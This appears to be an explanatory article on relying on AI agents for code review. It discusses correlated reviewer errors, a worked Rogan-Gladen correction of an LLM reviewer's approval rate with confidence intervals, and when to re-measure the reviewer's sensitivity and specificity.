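Monperrus argues that agents can serve every purpose of code review: finding defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge and keeping a team aware of changes. Developers at large companies spend 10% to 15% of their working time on reviews, and agents increase the amount of code without giving developers more time to read it. Human approval of agents' code then becomes a formality, because the code looks right, the tests pass and real scrutiny takes too long. Monperrus would reserve human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which a named person is legally responsible.

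His main answer to the objection that a model may silently approve a fault is to require approval from several independent agents, possibly with different models and prompts, for each change. He also wants reviewers to answer "I don't know" when they are unsure.

Agreement among reviewers is more reliable when their mistakes are more independent. If each of five reviewers approves 40% of faulty changes and their mistakes are independent, all five approve a faulty change only 1% of the time. But suppose no current model can detect a quarter of the faults, and each reviewer independently misses a fifth of the rest. Each reviewer still approves 40% of faulty changes, but all five approve the same faulty change 25% of the time. Adding more reviewers would hardly lower that figure.

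Requiring all five reviewers to approve a change also means rejecting more correct changes. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of correct changes, and these mistakes are independent, the unanimity rule rejects 23% of correct changes.

Monperrus's paper argues from existing evidence rather than a new experiment. Its case against routine human approval is strong where people barely read the code. The maintainers accepted 68% of changes that had already been merged, which shows how inconsistent even careful human review can be. The case for relying on consensus among models is weaker, because Agarwal's agents agreed on a flaw in OpenSSL that a practical test then disproved. A person or a test can also be wrong, but is less likely to be wrong for the same reason as every model in the group.

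### Correcting the approval rate with a labelled sample

People can also measure how often the reviewer errs and then adjust its results. Suppose agents have submitted 500 changes to the booking service, and the reviewer has approved 400, or 80%. The team wants to know what share of the 500 is correct.

Two error rates are necessary for this. Sensitivity is the share of correct code that the reviewer approves, and specificity is the share of faulty code that it rejects. The reviewer approves some changes rightly and some wrongly:

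approval rate = true share correct × sensitivity + (1 − true share correct) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published for medical tests in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models:

true share correct = (approval rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

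The team has experts label 100 correct and 100 faulty changes. The reviewer approves 95 of the correct ones and rejects 60 of the faulty ones, so its sensitivity is 0.95 and its specificity is 0.60. With an overall approval rate of 0.80, the estimated share of changes that are correct is (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.60 − 1), or about 73%.

The approval rate was seven points too high in this example. With the same error rates, it would be too high whenever less than 89% of the code is correct and too low whenever more than 89% is.

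The correction applies to the batch as a whole and can't identify which changes are faulty. In this example, an approved change has an 86% chance of being correct, and a rejected one has an 18% chance. The correction also can't make an individual score, such as 8 out of 10, more accurate. A team that uses scores has to set a pass mark first, so that each score becomes an approval or a rejection.

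### How uncertain the corrected share is

The estimate depends on three measured rates, each with its own sampling error. If p is the approval rate among n changes, θ is the corrected share, and experts labelled m₁ correct and m₀ faulty changes, Lee and colleagues give its variance as approximately:

[p(1 − p) ÷ n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) ÷ m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ m₁] ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

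For the booking team, the corrected 95% interval runs from about 63% to 83%. The interval around the uncorrected approval rate is narrower, at 80% plus or minus 3.5 points, but it does not account for the reviewer's mistakes. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

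The labels might be better spent another way. The team could pick changes at random from the 500, have experts label those, and ignore the reviewer. The table compares the two uses of the same number of labels, with the error rates above:

| Labels | Margin when used for the correction | Margin when experts label a random sample |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | ±18 points | ±14 points |
| 100 | ±12 points | ±9 points |
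| 200 | ±10 points | ±6 points |
| 400 | ±8 points | ±4 points |

Direct labelling is better here at every size, because the reviewer approves too much faulty code. Lee and colleagues calculate that a reviewer equally accurate on correct and faulty code must be right more than about 85% of the time for the correction to give a narrower interval than direct labelling, even with unlimited reviews. None of the seven judge models they tested on a collection of human votes about chatbot answers was accurate enough.

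The correction is useful when the team can reuse its labels. The formula still works on next month's 500 changes without new labels, even if they contain more faulty code, as long as the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

Those labels also contain errors. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (2025) reports that people agree poorly on whether a patch is valid unless they share a rubric. In the paper's method, a model drafts a rubric for each bug, an expert corrects it once, and a judge model applies it to every patch for that bug. On 115 patches, the judge agreed moderately with people (a kappa of 0.57). Kappa rose to 0.75 on the 70% of patches where the human raters were unanimous. A team should therefore have at least two people label each change in the sample and settle their disagreements before it calculates the error rates.

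### When to measure the error rates again

The divisor, sensitivity + specificity − 1, determines how much the correction magnifies errors. For the booking team it is 0.55, so a one-point error in the approval rate moves the estimate by 1.8 points. A reviewer with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.10 has a divisor of 0.05, and the same error moves its estimate by 20 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) advises reporting the divisor with any corrected result and treating all estimates with caution when it is low.

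Error rates need to be measured again whenever the reviewer model or its prompt changes. In Mahmud's hardware tests, asking GPT-4.1 to trace the circuit first roughly doubled its sensitivity. The rates can also change with the model that wrote the code or the kind of code, because some faults are harder to see than others.

Old error rates can even reverse a comparison. Suppose the booking team switches to an author model whose faults are harder to spot, so the reviewer's specificity drops from 0.60 to 0.40. Only 68% of the new model's changes are correct, down from 73%, but the reviewer approves 84% of them. With the old error rates, the formula gives an estimate of 80% correct, so the team concludes that quality has risen by seven points, although it has actually dropped by five.

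Fiedler observed such a reversal in real data. Two judge models marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions. In mathematics, each judge marked both models' answers about equally well. In biology, the divisor for one judge was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, and a comparison that used one set of error rates for both models ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. In simulations with a similar gap, correcting with shared error rates gave results further from the truth than the uncorrected approval rates.

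The booking team can guard against this by labelling a small sample from each author model and checking whether the error rates differ by more than chance. The approval rate is a cruder check. With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60, the reviewer should approve between 40% and 95% of the code, whatever its quality. If it approves 98% of a large batch, the sensitivity figure, the specificity figure or both are out of date.
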